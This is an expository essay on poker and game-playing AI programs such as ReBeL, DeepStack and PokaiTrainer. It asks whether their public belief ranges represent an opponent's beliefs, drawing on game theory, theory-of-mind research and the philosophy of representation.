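Yu's program, PokaiTrainer, adapts Student of Games to competitive Pokémon battles. Each player has a team of six, secretly chooses four to bring, and starts with two of them on the field. Both players choose their moves at the same time. In the format Yu used, players see each other's teams but don't know how each Pokémon's strength is divided between qualities such as speed and power, or which two Pokémon the other player holds in reserve.

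Once the starting pair is visible, each player has six possible reserve pairs, which gives 36 combinations. PokaiTrainer keeps a probability for each of the opponent's six pairs and assumes that the opponent already knows PokaiTrainer's reserves and hidden numbers. It therefore needs no range for its own side and considers only six cases.

Yu notes that this assumption is cautious, since it gives the opponent more information than they have. It also means the program can't take advantage of what the opponent doesn't know. In the three-card game, a program that played A on this assumption would treat its card as visible to B. It would expect B to call whenever A bet with the queen and fold whenever A bet with the ace. A would therefore never bluff, and the program would expect an average of 1 chip instead of 1.5. PokaiTrainer still has reason to mix its actions, because each player chooses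 a move without seeing the other's.

The range PokaiTrainer keeps draws on more evidence about real players than the ranges in the poker programs do. It starts from a mixture of the program's own equilibrium solution and records of which Pokémon people tend to bring. For the hidden numbers, the program uses a short list of common choices and adjusts their probabilities based on how much damage an attack does or which Pokémon moves first. These estimates carry over between games in a best-of-three set. When the opponent acts, the program updates the probabilities of the reserve pairs using the strategy from its last solution, much as ReBeL does. It also limits the effect of any single observation, so one surprising action can't rule out a possibility.

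PokaiTrainer won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets against people on a public server. Its rating was usually between 1,350 and 1,400, slightly above its opponents' average of about 1,320. Against human players, it is therefore much weaker than Obscuro is in Fog of War chess.

Yu also replaced CFR with a search method that doesn't compute an equilibrium. The two versions were about equally strong when they played each other. Yu then tested each against an opponent that could see its strategy and all the hidden information. That opponent won 83.6% of games against the version without CFR, but only 49.6% against the version with it.

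## Whose beliefs a range describes

PokaiTrainer bases its range partly on records of which Pokémon people tend to bring. DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games use no information about the people they play. They compute every range from the rules and from strategies they have worked out themselves, so it isn't obvious whose beliefs, if anyone's, these ranges describe.

### One set of numbers, several readings

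A *first-order* belief is about the world, such as which card A holds, while a *second-order* belief is about what someone else believes. The same range can be either, depending on which side the program plays. The table shows the possible readings after A bets in the three-card game.

| Range | If the program plays A | If the program plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A's range: ace 2/3, queen 1/3 | What B would believe about the program's card, if B knew its strategy | The program's estimate of its opponent's card |
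| B's range: king 1 | The program's estimate of its opponent's card | What A would believe about the program's card |

A program playing as A can see A's card, so A's range can't be the program's own belief about that card. It could only be part of a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the opponent believes. The data doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of belief. ReBeL's network receives both ranges in the same format, whichever side ReBeL is playing.

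Even as a first-order belief, the range describes a worst-case opponent. When DeepStack plays B, it arrives at 2/3 and 1/3 by considering an opponent who may have played in any way so far. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes safe methods of this kind as letting the opponent "adversarially choose a strategy it could have played in the past". The actual opponent may hold the ace more or less often than this range implies.

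A program could instead assume that the opponent has followed a particular strategy, which would make the range a real estimate. But this is unsafe search. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* notes that any fixed belief about an opponent's past decisions can lead to highly exploitable play.

### What the developers claim

Moravčík and colleagues argue that poker requires "recursive reasoning", because what an opponent's bet reveals depends on what the opponent knows about our cards, which depends on what our own bets have revealed. Brown and colleagues describe a PBS as including all the players' beliefs about what state they may be in. Meta AI's public announcement of the program, *ReBeL* (2020), makes the strongest claim, that ReBeL can assess the chances that its opponent "thinks it has, for example, a pair of aces".

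The recursion in DeepStack takes place in its solver, which repeatedly updates each player's strategy in response to the other's latest one but never stores a belief about a belief. Moravčík and colleagues similarly write that CFR reasons recursively by adapting its strategy against itself.

Meta AI's sentence could mean that ReBeL assesses how much probability the opponent gives to ReBeL having aces, or how likely it is that the opponent has become convinced that ReBeL has them. A PBS contains the probability that an onlooker would give to aces if the onlooker knew ReBeL's strategy but saw no hidden cards. It doesn't contain either of the other two numbers. Unlike the onlooker, the opponent can see their own two cards and may not know ReBeL's strategy.

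### The opponent sees a card too

Kuhn poker, played with a jack, queen and king, shows how much the opponent's own card can matter. In one equilibrium strategy, the first player always bets the king, bets the jack one time in three, and never bets the queen. After a bet, the public range is 3/4 king and 1/4 jack, but the second player's belief depends on the card they hold.

| Second player's card | How likely an onlooker thinks this card is | Second player's probability for the king | Second player's probability for the jack |
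|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 3/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Queen | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| King | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

The second player's belief matches the public range only if they hold the queen. If they hold the jack, they are certain that the first player has the king, and if they hold the king, they are certain that the first player has the jack. Weighted by the onlooker's probabilities for the second player's card, the average probability that the first player has the king is 3/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/8 × 0 = 3/4, as in the public range.

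The first player knows more than the onlooker and should expect a different average. A first player bluffing with the jack knows that the second player is equally likely to have the queen or the king. On average, that second player assigns a probability of only 3/8 to the first player having the king. A bluffer who mistook the public range for the opponent's belief would think the bluff twice as convincing as it is. A first player who has the king should expect an average of 7/8.

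The same effect applies to Meta AI's example of a pair of aces. Before any betting, 6 of the 1,326 possible hands are pairs of aces, so the public range assigns them a probability of 0.45%. An opponent should put the probability at 0.49% if they hold no ace, 0.24% if they hold one, and 0.08% if they hold two.

ReBeL does allow for these differences. To value a hand, it needs the probability of each history given that hand and the other player's range, which Brown and colleagues write as

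p(h | sᵢ, β₋ᵢ)

where h is the history, sᵢ is player i's information state and β₋ᵢ is the range of the other player. For a second player with the jack in Kuhn poker, this gives a probability of 1 to histories in which the first player has the king. So all three rows of the table play a part in the calculation, even though the PBS lists only the public range. Meta AI's claim is therefore closer to the truth about ReBeL's calculations than about the PBS itself, provided the opponent knows ReBeL's strategy.

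### Who knows whose strategy

The common-knowledge assumption covers both players' strategies. A program needs the opponent's strategy to estimate the opponent's cards, and we can read the program's own range as the opponent's belief only if the opponent knows the program's strategy.

ReBeL can play safely without knowing the opponent's strategy because it follows a randomly chosen iteration of its solver. But this doesn't give the opponent any knowledge of ReBeL's strategy.

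Because ReBeL picks an iteration at random, its own range can differ even from the belief of an opponent who knows the algorithm. Suppose ReBeL plays A and uses the eight iterations described earlier. If it picks iteration 2, it bets only the ace, so its range after a bet is 100% ace. If it picks iteration 4, it bets both cards, so its range is 50% ace. The opponent doesn't know which iteration was picked and has to average over all eight, in which A bets the ace 94% of the time and the queen 56% of the time. After a bet, the opponent should therefore put the probability of an ace at about 0.63 in either case.

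The gap is probably smaller in ReBeL's poker program. DeepStack has no gap, because anyone who repeated its calculation would get the same range for its hand.

### How common knowledge flattens beliefs about beliefs

After A bets, B has a belief about A's card. A has a belief about B's belief, B has a belief about that, and so on without end. If both players know A's strategy, and both know that they know it, each of these beliefs is easy to work out. B assigns probability 2/3 to the ace, A knows this, and B knows that A knows it.

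In Kuhn poker, the levels of belief don't all reduce to one number. A first player with the jack thinks the second player is equally likely to be certain that the first player has the jack or to think there is a 3/4 chance that the first player has the king. All the uncertainty about beliefs comes from uncertainty about the cards, so a program with the ranges can work out any level it needs without storing them all.

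The economist John Harsanyi developed a general version of this idea in the 1960s. He described each player by a *type*, which covers everything private about that player, including their beliefs about the others. As Garrido-Merchán explains, Harsanyi's transformation turns a situation with such private information into a game that begins with a chance move. This move assigns each player a type, much as a dealer gives each player cards.

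In the poker programs, a player's type is only the hand they hold. A has two types, the ace and the queen, and B has one, the king. Harsanyi's framework would also allow several types of B that all hold the king but have different beliefs about A.

Suppose that with probability w, B is a naive player who is sure A never bluffs and so always folds. Otherwise B is an informed player who knows A's strategy, and both A and the informed B know w. When w is below 1/2, A should still bluff with half the queens. The informed B makes up for the naive B's folds by calling with probability 1 / (2(1 − w)), for example 2/3 of the time when w is 1/4, so A still faces a call half the time overall and averages 1.5 chips. When w is above 1/2, the informed B can't make up for those folds even by calling every time, so A should bluff with every queen and averages 1 + w chips. A therefore gains from the chance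 that B is naive only when w is above 1/2.

Brown and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree* for the idea of common knowledge. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. In the referee game, both players give a probability of 2/3 that A's card is the ace, and these probabilities are common knowledge. At an ordinary table, A has seen the card and gives the ace a probability of 1 or 0, while B gives it 2/3. They can disagree because B doesn't know A's probability. A single range can therefore describe both players' beliefs about A's card in the referee game, but at an ordinary table it can describe at most B's.

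Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's conjecture about what that player will do, so no one has to randomize consciously. In the three-card game, B thinks there is a 1/2 chance that A will bet a queen, and A thinks there is a 1/2 chance that B will call. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know each other's conjectures, and know that both are rational. Neither has to know that the other knows these things, and so on. For three or more players, the conditions are stronger and include common knowledge of the conjectures.

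If A and B meet these conditions, the 2/3 in A's range is B's actual belief. But the theorem derives an equilibrium from what the players know, so a program that has only computed an equilibrium can't use the theorem to infer that its opponent has the matching beliefs.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, attach beliefs to the players themselves. They require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. Checking this requires specifying what a player believes about the course of the game at each *information set*, a group of positions that the player can't tell apart. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, explains that an *assessment* consists of the players' strategies and a probability distribution over the positions in each information set.

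In Kuhn poker, a second player who faces a bet is in one of three information sets, one for each card they could hold, and the three rows of the table above give the player's beliefs in each set. The first player's information sets also distinguish the cards that player could hold, so the first player is always certain of their own card. When a program plays first, its own range therefore matches none of the beliefs that Kreps and Wilson would assign to the program. The nearest match is the second player's belief about the program's card, which depends on the second player's own card.

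Kreps and Wilson also require beliefs at information sets that equilibrium play never reaches, where Bayes' rule would divide by zero. A program doesn't have this problem with its own range, because it only takes actions that have nonzero probability under its strategy.

### An opponent with the wrong idea of A

All these results concern an assumed opponent who meets certain conditions, which an actual opponent may not meet. Suppose a program plays A at the equilibrium bluffing rate against three different people.

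| What B believes about A | B's probability for the ace after a bet | B's reply | Program's average | Best possible average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A never bluffs | 1 | Always folds | 1.5 | 2, by betting every queen |
| A bluffs with half the queens | 2/3 | Calls half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A always bluffs | 1/2 | Always calls | 1.5 | 2, by never bluffing |

The program's range after a bet is 2/3 ace in every row, so it matches only the second person's belief. The other two are mistaken in opposite directions, and A would have to make opposite changes to profit from them. To choose the right change, A needs information about the actual B that the range doesn't contain. DeepStack still computes 2/3 even if B folds to a hundred bets in a row.

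The program uses 2/3 from the first deal, whether or not B is paying attention, so it is hard to defend the range as a forecast of what B will eventually believe. A B who always folds never sees A's queens after a bet, but an attentive one might still learn A's bluffing rate by noticing that A bets on 3/4 of the deals, when a player who never bluffed would bet on only half.

### Estimating the actual opponent

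Other programs try to win the extra half chip by estimating how a particular opponent plays. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper that dates from 2005, start with a probability distribution over strategies the opponent might use and update it after every hand:

P(strategy | hands seen) ∝ P(strategy) × P(hands seen | strategy)

If the players show their cards at the end of a hand, the program multiplies the probabilities of the opponent's actions with those cards. If someone folds and the cards stay hidden, it adds the probabilities for all the cards the opponent could have held.

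In the three-card game, suppose A thinks B either always folds or calls half the time, with equal probability. A player who calls half the time folds five times in a row with probability 1/32, so after five straight folds A should put the probability that B always folds at 32/33 and bet every queen.

A has learned how B acts, but not why. B may fold because B thinks that A never bluffs, or simply because B hates losing chips. Both explanations predict the same folds, but if A showed B a queen after a successful bluff, B might start calling in the first case and keep folding in the second. To predict B's response, a program would need a model of B's beliefs as well as B's strategy.

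Southey and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em, the small game with a six-card deck. They drew 1,000 strategies from their starting distribution, and their programs learned to exploit opponents from the same distribution within 200 hands. They point out that such opponents are the best case for the method. The method also assumes that opponents never change their strategies, an assumption they call unrealistic. They don't address opponents who learn, or the problem of "effectively deceiving them", because they consider both too hard even in very small games.

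Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, estimate the opponent's range instead of the whole strategy. Their program chooses a strategy for the rest of the game by maximizing

α × (average saving, weighted by the estimated range) + (1 − α) × (saving against the worst-case hand)

The saving for each hand is how much less that hand can earn under the new strategy than under the program's original one. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the program gives its estimate.

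Suppose the program plays B and estimates that A bets every queen, which makes the range 1/2 ace and 1/2 queen. If B calls with probability c, the saving is 1 − 2c against the ace and 4c − 2 against the queen. When α is below 2/3, B's best choice is still to call half the time. When α is above 2/3, it is to call every time. A then averages 1 chip if the estimate is right, but can average 2 by switching to betting only the ace. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove a limit on exploitability for small enough values of α. In this example, the limit applies only to values too small for B to exploit A at all.

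DeepStack also used an estimated range for its opponent, as Liu and colleagues point out, but it took the estimate from its own solution and used it to save time. Their program can take the estimate from a model of the actual opponent. Both programs estimate the opponent's cards, but neither estimate includes what the opponent thinks about the program's cards.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, count how often an opponent takes each action in broad groups of situations. Their program treats a frequency as a weakness only when the data show that it differs from the equilibrium frequency by more than 10 percentage points. It then solves a game in which the opponent must follow the estimated strategy with probability p and otherwise chooses freely. If the estimated strategy is to fold every time, this is mathematically the same as the game with a naive and an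 informed B, with p in place of w. But p controls how boldly the program plays, and isn't meant as an estimate of how likely B is to be naive.

Before using a new strategy, the program calculates exactly how much the best possible opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a fixed budget. A wrong estimate can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but can't push its expected loss above the budget. Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for strong evidence before it deviates from equilibrium. Another method used the same estimates without the check, and its exploitability was 13.6 times the budget. The exact check is possible only in games small enough to search completely.

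A program that learns from its opponent's play can be misled. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive opponents. In the three-card game, B could fold to every bet until A started bluffing with every queen, then call every time, which would reduce A's average to 1 chip. Folding wouldn't hurt B's average result while A was still bluffing at the equilibrium rate, because A averages 1.5 chips whether B folds or calls. DeepStack isn't vulnerable to this trick because it keeps no record of how B plays.

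Southey and colleagues did include beliefs in one version of their method. For Texas hold'em, they described the opponent's play with five numbers, such as how strong a hand the opponent needs to bet or raise and how often the opponent bluffs, folds and sets traps. Five more numbers describe how the opponent thinks the program plays. If the opponent thinks the program never bluffs, the bluffing rate in this second set is zero. Unlike any range in DeepStack, ReBeL or Student of Games, the second set is an estimate of what the actual opponent believes about the program's strategy.

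Over 280 matches of 200 hands each, the program performed about as well as an earlier one that relied on observed frequencies, and slightly better towards the end. Southey and colleagues drew the opponents from their own starting distribution and didn't test the second set of numbers separately, so it is unclear whether modelling the opponent's beliefs helped.

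## Whether a range counts as a representation of another's belief

After A bets, a program playing A stores an own range of 2/3 ace and 1/3 queen, whatever B believes. The range might still represent B's belief, just as an out-of-date map still represents a city. Whether it does depends on what we require of a representation, and there is no agreed answer. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and doubt that even they themselves would all accept any single definition.

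Four requirements matter here:

- *Information.* The state carries information about its target, which is the thing it represents.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to decide what to do.
- *Error.* The state can be wrong about its target.
- *Separation.* The state can differ from the system's own view of the facts.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes the first three for judging whether part of a language model represents a property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is plural. She offers them as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim they are necessary and sufficient. The separation requirement comes from research on whether children and animals understand beliefs.

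### Whether the range carries information about B

In the weakest sense that Baker and colleagues describe, a state represents anything it statistically depends on. By that standard, your heart rate represents how excited you are, and green leaves represent past sunlight.

The table applies this standard to A's own range by comparing it with the beliefs of two people who might be playing B. A follows the equilibrium strategy in both cases. All the numbers are probabilities that A has the ace.

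| Public state | Program's own range | B knows A's strategy | B thinks A never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has not acted yet | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A has bet | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| A has checked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column the probability rises after a bet and falls to zero after a check, so anyone who could read the own range would have a fair idea of how either person's belief had moved. But after a bet the range is 2/3 against both people, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

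The range and the beliefs move together because both respond to A's actions, just as two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together without measuring each other. Baker and colleagues exclude spurious dependence, but it is debatable whether this dependence is spurious.

We define the assumed opponent by the same calculation that produces the range, so the perfect match between them is little evidence that the range represents another's belief.

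### Changing the range without changing the card

A system may contain information that it never uses, so Harding proposes altering the part that carries the information and checking whether the system's performance changes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes such an experiment. Researchers find a pattern of activity inside a language model that seems to mark statements as true, then replace it with the pattern for false statements. If the model gets worse at judging statements such as "Paris is in France", it was probably using the pattern.

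We can do the same to a program's own range on paper. Suppose the program plays A and holds the queen. We keep the queen and change only the starting probability of the ace.

| Starting probability of the ace | How often A bets the queen | Probability of the ace after a bet | B's reply | A's average with the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/18 of the time | 2/3 | Calls half the time | 0 |
| 0.5 | Half the time | 2/3 | Calls half the time | 0 |
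| 0.9 | Always | 0.9 | Always folds | 2 |

A holds the queen and B holds the king in every row. A bluffs more as the ace's share of the range rises, even though A doesn't have the ace. When that share is 0.9, the queen's share is only 0.1, so by calling B would lose 2 chips nine times in ten and win 4 chips one time in ten. That is an average loss of 1.4 chips, so B folds.

This works for a program that solves the game from a complete PBS, as ReBeL does. DeepStack would need a second change, because it also stores an upper limit on the value of B's king. That limit is 0.5 chips at the start of the game, and with a range of 0.9 ace, every bluffing rate keeps the king's value below it. If we also lower the limit to 0, the program has to bet every queen.

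The table assumes that B also knows the new starting probability. We could instead change only the number in the program's memory and leave the real chance of an ace at 1/2. The program would still bet every queen. If B knew this, B would take the chance of an ace after a bet to be 1/2 and call every time, and A's average over both cards would fall from 1.5 chips to 1.

The program's own range clearly meets the use requirement. But the experiment can't show what the program uses the number for, because the result would be the same whether 0.9 stood for B's belief or just for how often A is dealt the ace.

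### Whether the range can be wrong about B

The philosopher Fred Dretske separated information from representation, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but this requires no mind or purpose. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adds that information in this sense is always true, while a representation can be false. A rock in the sun conveys the temperature as a thermometer does, but the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, so unlike the rock it can be wrong if it is faulty.

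Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with the common experience of seeing a face in an electrical outlet. A brain area might respond the same way to faces and to outlets that look like faces. If we considered only the information it carried, we would say it correctly represented "a face or an outlet". We can call its response to an outlet a mistake only if we assume that its function is to detect other people.

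The program's range for its own hand can be wrong. When we changed the value in the program's memory to 0.9, it did not match how often A would hold the ace, and the error cost A half a chip per deal.

It is harder to say whether the range is wrong when B thinks A never bluffs. After a bet, B then gives the ace a probability of 1, while A's own range gives it 2/3. This is an error only if the range is meant to match what B believes. The developers designed it to help protect the program against an opponent who knows its strategy, and for that purpose 2/3 is correct whatever B believes. The program still averages the 1.5 chips that equilibrium play guarantees. But if we describe its task as winning as much as possible from this particular B, it falls half a chip short because its range doesn't match B's belief.

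So the answer depends on how we describe the task. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant to finding the way through but useful for climbing out.

Harding suggests another way to identify the task, taken from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which is to ask which of the system's behaviours have been stabilized by selection or learning. ReBeL learned by playing against itself, so in training both sides used the same PBS and knew each other's strategies. Training never penalized it for misjudging an opponent with different beliefs. This suggests that if the range has the function of matching anyone's belief, it is an informed opponent's.

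Some philosophers would drop the error requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation needn't be part of the test, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour on its own. Even without the requirement, we would still have to decide whether the range is about B's belief or about A's cards.

### The false-belief test

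Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and asked whether chimpanzees have it. In their study, a chimpanzee chose photographs that showed the solution to a human actor's problem. According to Open University course material, several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, objected that the chimpanzee might have solved the problem itself, without any idea what the actor wanted.

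Tests with false beliefs avoid this objection. In Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. Children who have watched this must say where Maxi will look for the chocolate. A child who relies only on what they know will wrongly point to the second cupboard.

The program's range for its own hand passes a simple version of this test. A program that holds the queen assigns a probability of 0 to holding the ace, yet it chooses its strategy using a range that gives the ace 1/2 before the bet and 2/3 after it. It keeps its actual card separate from the range and uses both. The range helps determine the strategy for every card it could hold, and the actual card determines which part of that strategy it follows.

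Scotland Yard is closer to the Maxi story because Student of Games, like the children, has to distinguish where something is from where someone else might look for it. When it plays as Mr. X, it is given his actual station, but its range still includes the other stations he could have reached.

But children also have to notice what Maxi in particular saw. If Maxi had peeped through the door, the right answer would change. Student of Games uses what the rules allow the detectives to see, so the range would stay the same if a human player failed to notice a taxi move. By definition, everyone has observed the public state, so a PBS can't describe an opponent who missed part of it.

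### The case that a range is enough

The argument that the own range represents B's belief has five steps:

1. To work out how B should respond to a bet, the program's solver combines B's payoffs with a probability that A has the ace.
2. We explain people's actions by combining what they want with what they believe. In the solver's model of B, the probability plays the part of the belief.
3. The program's own strategy depends on this probability, which can differ from what the program knows about its card.
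4. A model of someone's belief can be simplified or mistaken and still be a model of a belief.
5. The own range therefore represents B's belief, although it treats B as an ideal reasoner who knows A's strategy.

McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) supports this reasoning. He argued that it is sometimes correct to attribute beliefs to a machine, if we do so conservatively. He considered the attribution legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Dennett (1971) made a related argument about a chess computer, whose moves we can often predict by asking what it would make sense to do given its information and goals.

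McCarthy applied his test even to a simple thermostat and attributed just three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He thought that machines of the time rarely had beliefs about beliefs, but that they would need them in some situations, such as when robots compete and cooperate in a simulated world. He argued that to do well, a robot would have to attribute beliefs and purposes to the others and assume that they would act in ways they believed would achieve their goals. A poker solver uses much the same assumption about B.

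Step 4 is also sound as a general principle. Someone playing a stranger has to start with a general idea of how people think. Their idea of what the stranger believes may be quite wrong, but we would still call it an idea of what the stranger believes.

### The case that it is not enough

The opposing argument starts from how the program computes the range:

1. The program computes its own range from the public record and its own strategy.
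2. Nothing about the actual opponent enters the calculation. The range would be the same if B decided by tossing a coin.
3. To represent what B believes, a state must either depend on B's belief or have the job of matching it.
4. The own range depends on B's belief at most in the way that one thermometer's reading depends on another's, and its job is to protect the program against the best-informed opponent.
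5. The own range therefore represents how often A would have each card after these bets. Calling it B's belief is our interpretation.

Researchers who study animals have had a similar dispute. Suppose a chimpanzee takes food only when a stronger rival can't see the food. The chimpanzee may understand what the rival sees, or it may have learned that rivals facing the food tend to grab it. Researchers call these explanations mind-reading and behaviour-reading, and they often predict the same actions.

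Heyes's (1998) review, *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, found that research had made no substantial progress in showing that apes have concepts such as "want" and "know". *Chimpanzee minds* raises the possibility that people can't help seeing the chimpanzee's mind as a copy of their own. Call and Tomasello (2008), by contrast, found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but at that time no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

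Deception may not settle the question, even though misleading another animal seems to require representing its state of mind. *Thoughts about Thoughts* points out that the other animal's behavior is what matters to the deceiver in these cases. Similarly, A gains nothing from B's belief unless B folds.

In the three-card game, a program can even find the right bluffing rate by considering only B's actions. It can pick the rate that earns A the most when B responds in the way that is worst for A. This is pure behaviour-reading, because the calculation uses neither a range nor Bayes' rule.

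### Replies from each side

Supporters of the belief reading can answer that this shortcut isn't available in Texas hold'em. If two betting histories lead to the same ranges, cards and pot, ReBeL's network gives the same values for both. The range therefore sums up many different observations and affects many later decisions, as we would expect of a belief.

That answer is weaker than it looks. The size of the pot also summarizes many different bets and affects many later decisions, yet nobody thinks it represents a belief.

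The comparison with a coin in step 2 of the opposing argument isn't decisive either. People sometimes attribute thoughts to things that have none. Someone may believe, for example, that a fruit machine knows when they are running out of money. They are wrong about the machine, but they still represent it as having thoughts. Sceptics can reply that such people could learn that they are wrong, while DeepStack's range would be the same after a thousand hands against the coin. Yet some people never learn, and we don't conclude that they have no opinion about what others think.

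The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that the simpler description explains just as much. McCarthy held that if a smaller set of beliefs accounts for everything a machine does, we should prefer it to a larger set. We can explain all of the program's play by saying that it tracks how often it would hold the ace after these bets and works out B's best reply. Adding a belief about what B thinks doesn't help us predict anything more. Similarly, McCarthy didn't credit his thermostat with understanding the concept "too cold", and wrote that the internal structure of the phrase "is a part of our language, not its".

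Herrmann and Levinstein give another reason for caution. They propose four standards for saying that a language model has a belief:

| Standard | What it requires of a language model | How the own range compares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's beliefs are mostly true where it should know the answer | It matches the belief of a B who knows A's strategy, but not of one who doesn't |
| Coherence | The beliefs fit together and follow the rules of probability | Its probabilities add up to 1, and Bayes' rule links them from one action to the next |
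| Uniformity | The same method of reading the beliefs works across subjects | It has the same format in every public state |
| Use | The model uses the beliefs to decide what to output | Changing it changes how often A bluffs |

These standards concern a system's own beliefs about the world, so we have to adapt the accuracy standard to test whether a range matches someone else's belief.

They also warn that a pattern can pass an accuracy test by tracking something that merely coincides with the truth in the test examples. In earlier work, they tested a method that had distinguished true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy. When they added statements containing "not", its accuracy fell to 40–60%.

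A player's own range has a similar problem. If B knows A's strategy, B's belief that A has an ace after a bet equals the frequency with which A's bets come from an ace, so tests with informed opponents can't show whether A's range represents the frequency or the belief. If B instead thinks A never bluffs, the frequency is 2/3 and B's belief is 1, and A's range stays at 2/3, matching the frequency.

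This favours the sceptics where the actual opponent is concerned. We can reasonably call the range a model of what an informed onlooker would believe, even though no such onlooker need exist. But for DeepStack or ReBeL to represent what the actual opponent believes, the range would have to be connected to that person, and it isn't.

Even so, the programs do more than count how often they have each card. ReBeL's solver works out what a player with each possible hand should conclude, as the Kuhn poker example showed, and takes account of what that player can win. It accounts for what opponents want and can see, but not for the possibility that they are mistaken about the program's strategy. This is close to what Call and Tomasello concluded about chimpanzees in 2008, though the similarity doesn't show that the solver and chimpanzees work in the same way.

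### Partners who share their beliefs

Foerster and colleagues, who developed the Hanabi program BAD, call its method of updating the public belief after each action "closely related" to the theory of mind reasoning people use to work out why someone did one thing and not another.

The comparison is fair, but it concerns what a player's action reveals about the cards that player can see. It doesn't require one player to think about another's beliefs, a task the public belief was meant to avoid.

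BAD's public belief is also tied much more closely to the other player than a poker program's range is, because BAD's partner follows the strategy that the calculation assumes and computes the same public belief. If Foerster and colleagues trained the pair to use a different strategy, both partners' public beliefs would change together. This connection depends on the shared training, and would break if a person joined the game with their own ideas about what hints mean.

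In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) gave beliefs a more direct role. Their method, policy belief learning, trains partners for cooperative games such as the bidding in bridge, where players can use bids to tell a partner about their hidden cards. Each agent has one neural network that estimates the partner's private information from the partner's actions, and another that chooses the agent's actions.

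During training, agents earn an extra reward for improving their partner's belief about their own private information:

reward = smallest error in the partner's belief so far − error after the action

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. When only one answer is true, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability given to that answer.

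Suppose A and B were partners and A held the queen. Before A acts, B gives the queen a probability of 1/2, an error of 0.69. After a check, B would know that A has the queen and the error would fall to 0, so A would gain an extra 0.69. A bet would lower B's probability for the queen to 1/3 and raise the error to 1.10, so A would lose 0.41. Tian and colleagues multiply this gain or loss by a weight and add it to the game's ordinary reward.

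In the basic version of the method, A's reward comes from B's belief network. If B interpreted checks differently, A would get a different reward for checking. Neither DeepStack's range nor ReBeL's depends on the other player's beliefs in this way.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version in which the partners have separate belief networks. A can't access B's network, so it uses its own to estimate what someone in B's position would conclude from A's actions. The researchers describe this as a possible step towards machine theory of mind, and acknowledge that it works only if the two networks are similar enough. A program that assumes its opponent uses Bayes' rule has the same weakness, though a learned network might at least copy a partner's habits.

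During play, an agent trained with policy belief learning feeds its action network its own cards, the public information and an estimate of the partner's private information, but no estimate of what the partner believes about the agent. Training has rewarded the agent for changing its partner's beliefs, but its calculations during play needn't include those beliefs. ReBeL, by contrast, computes an explicit distribution that we can read as an opponent's belief, but no actual opponent's belief has influenced it.

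### Bluffing without an explicit range

A program can bluff without representing its own range, so its bluffs don't show that it has one. For example, a program can play A with just two instructions: always bet the ace, and bet the queen half the time. It would bluff exactly as often as a program that solves the game from a PBS, and B couldn't tell the two apart.

Larger programs can also bluff without computing ranges as they play. Slumbot looks up its moves in a precomputed table. Začiragić and colleagues trained a deep Q-network in Leduc hold'em, and it learned to bluff from experience of what each action tended to win. DeepNash learned Stratego in advance and plays without search. Its developers report that it also bluffs, for example by moving weak pieces as if they were strong.

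The three programs acquired their strategies differently. A method such as CFR, which can fill in a lookup table, must track how likely the players are to reach each situation with each hand, so it uses something very like ranges before the program plays. The deep Q-network received no ranges during play or training, so its bluffs are better evidence that explicit ranges are unnecessary. However, it didn't play well enough to show that a program could reach equilibrium without them.

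These examples show that we can't infer that a program has a range from the fact that it bluffs. But in programs that do have one, the range affects play, because changing the starting probability from 0.5 to 0.9 changes what such a program does with a queen.

They also don't show that DeepNash or the deep Q-network lacks anything like a range inside it. A network could learn to track what its actions reveal without being designed to. Researchers could look for this with a *probe*, a small separate program used to predict some property from a network's internal activity. In Stratego, they could use a probe to predict the probability an informed opponent would assign to a certain piece being a bomb.

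A successful probe would show only that the network's activity contained the information. If a simple probe could extract it, Baker and colleagues would also consider it to be in a usable format. To find out whether the network used it, researchers would have to alter that activity and see whether the network bluffed more or less often.

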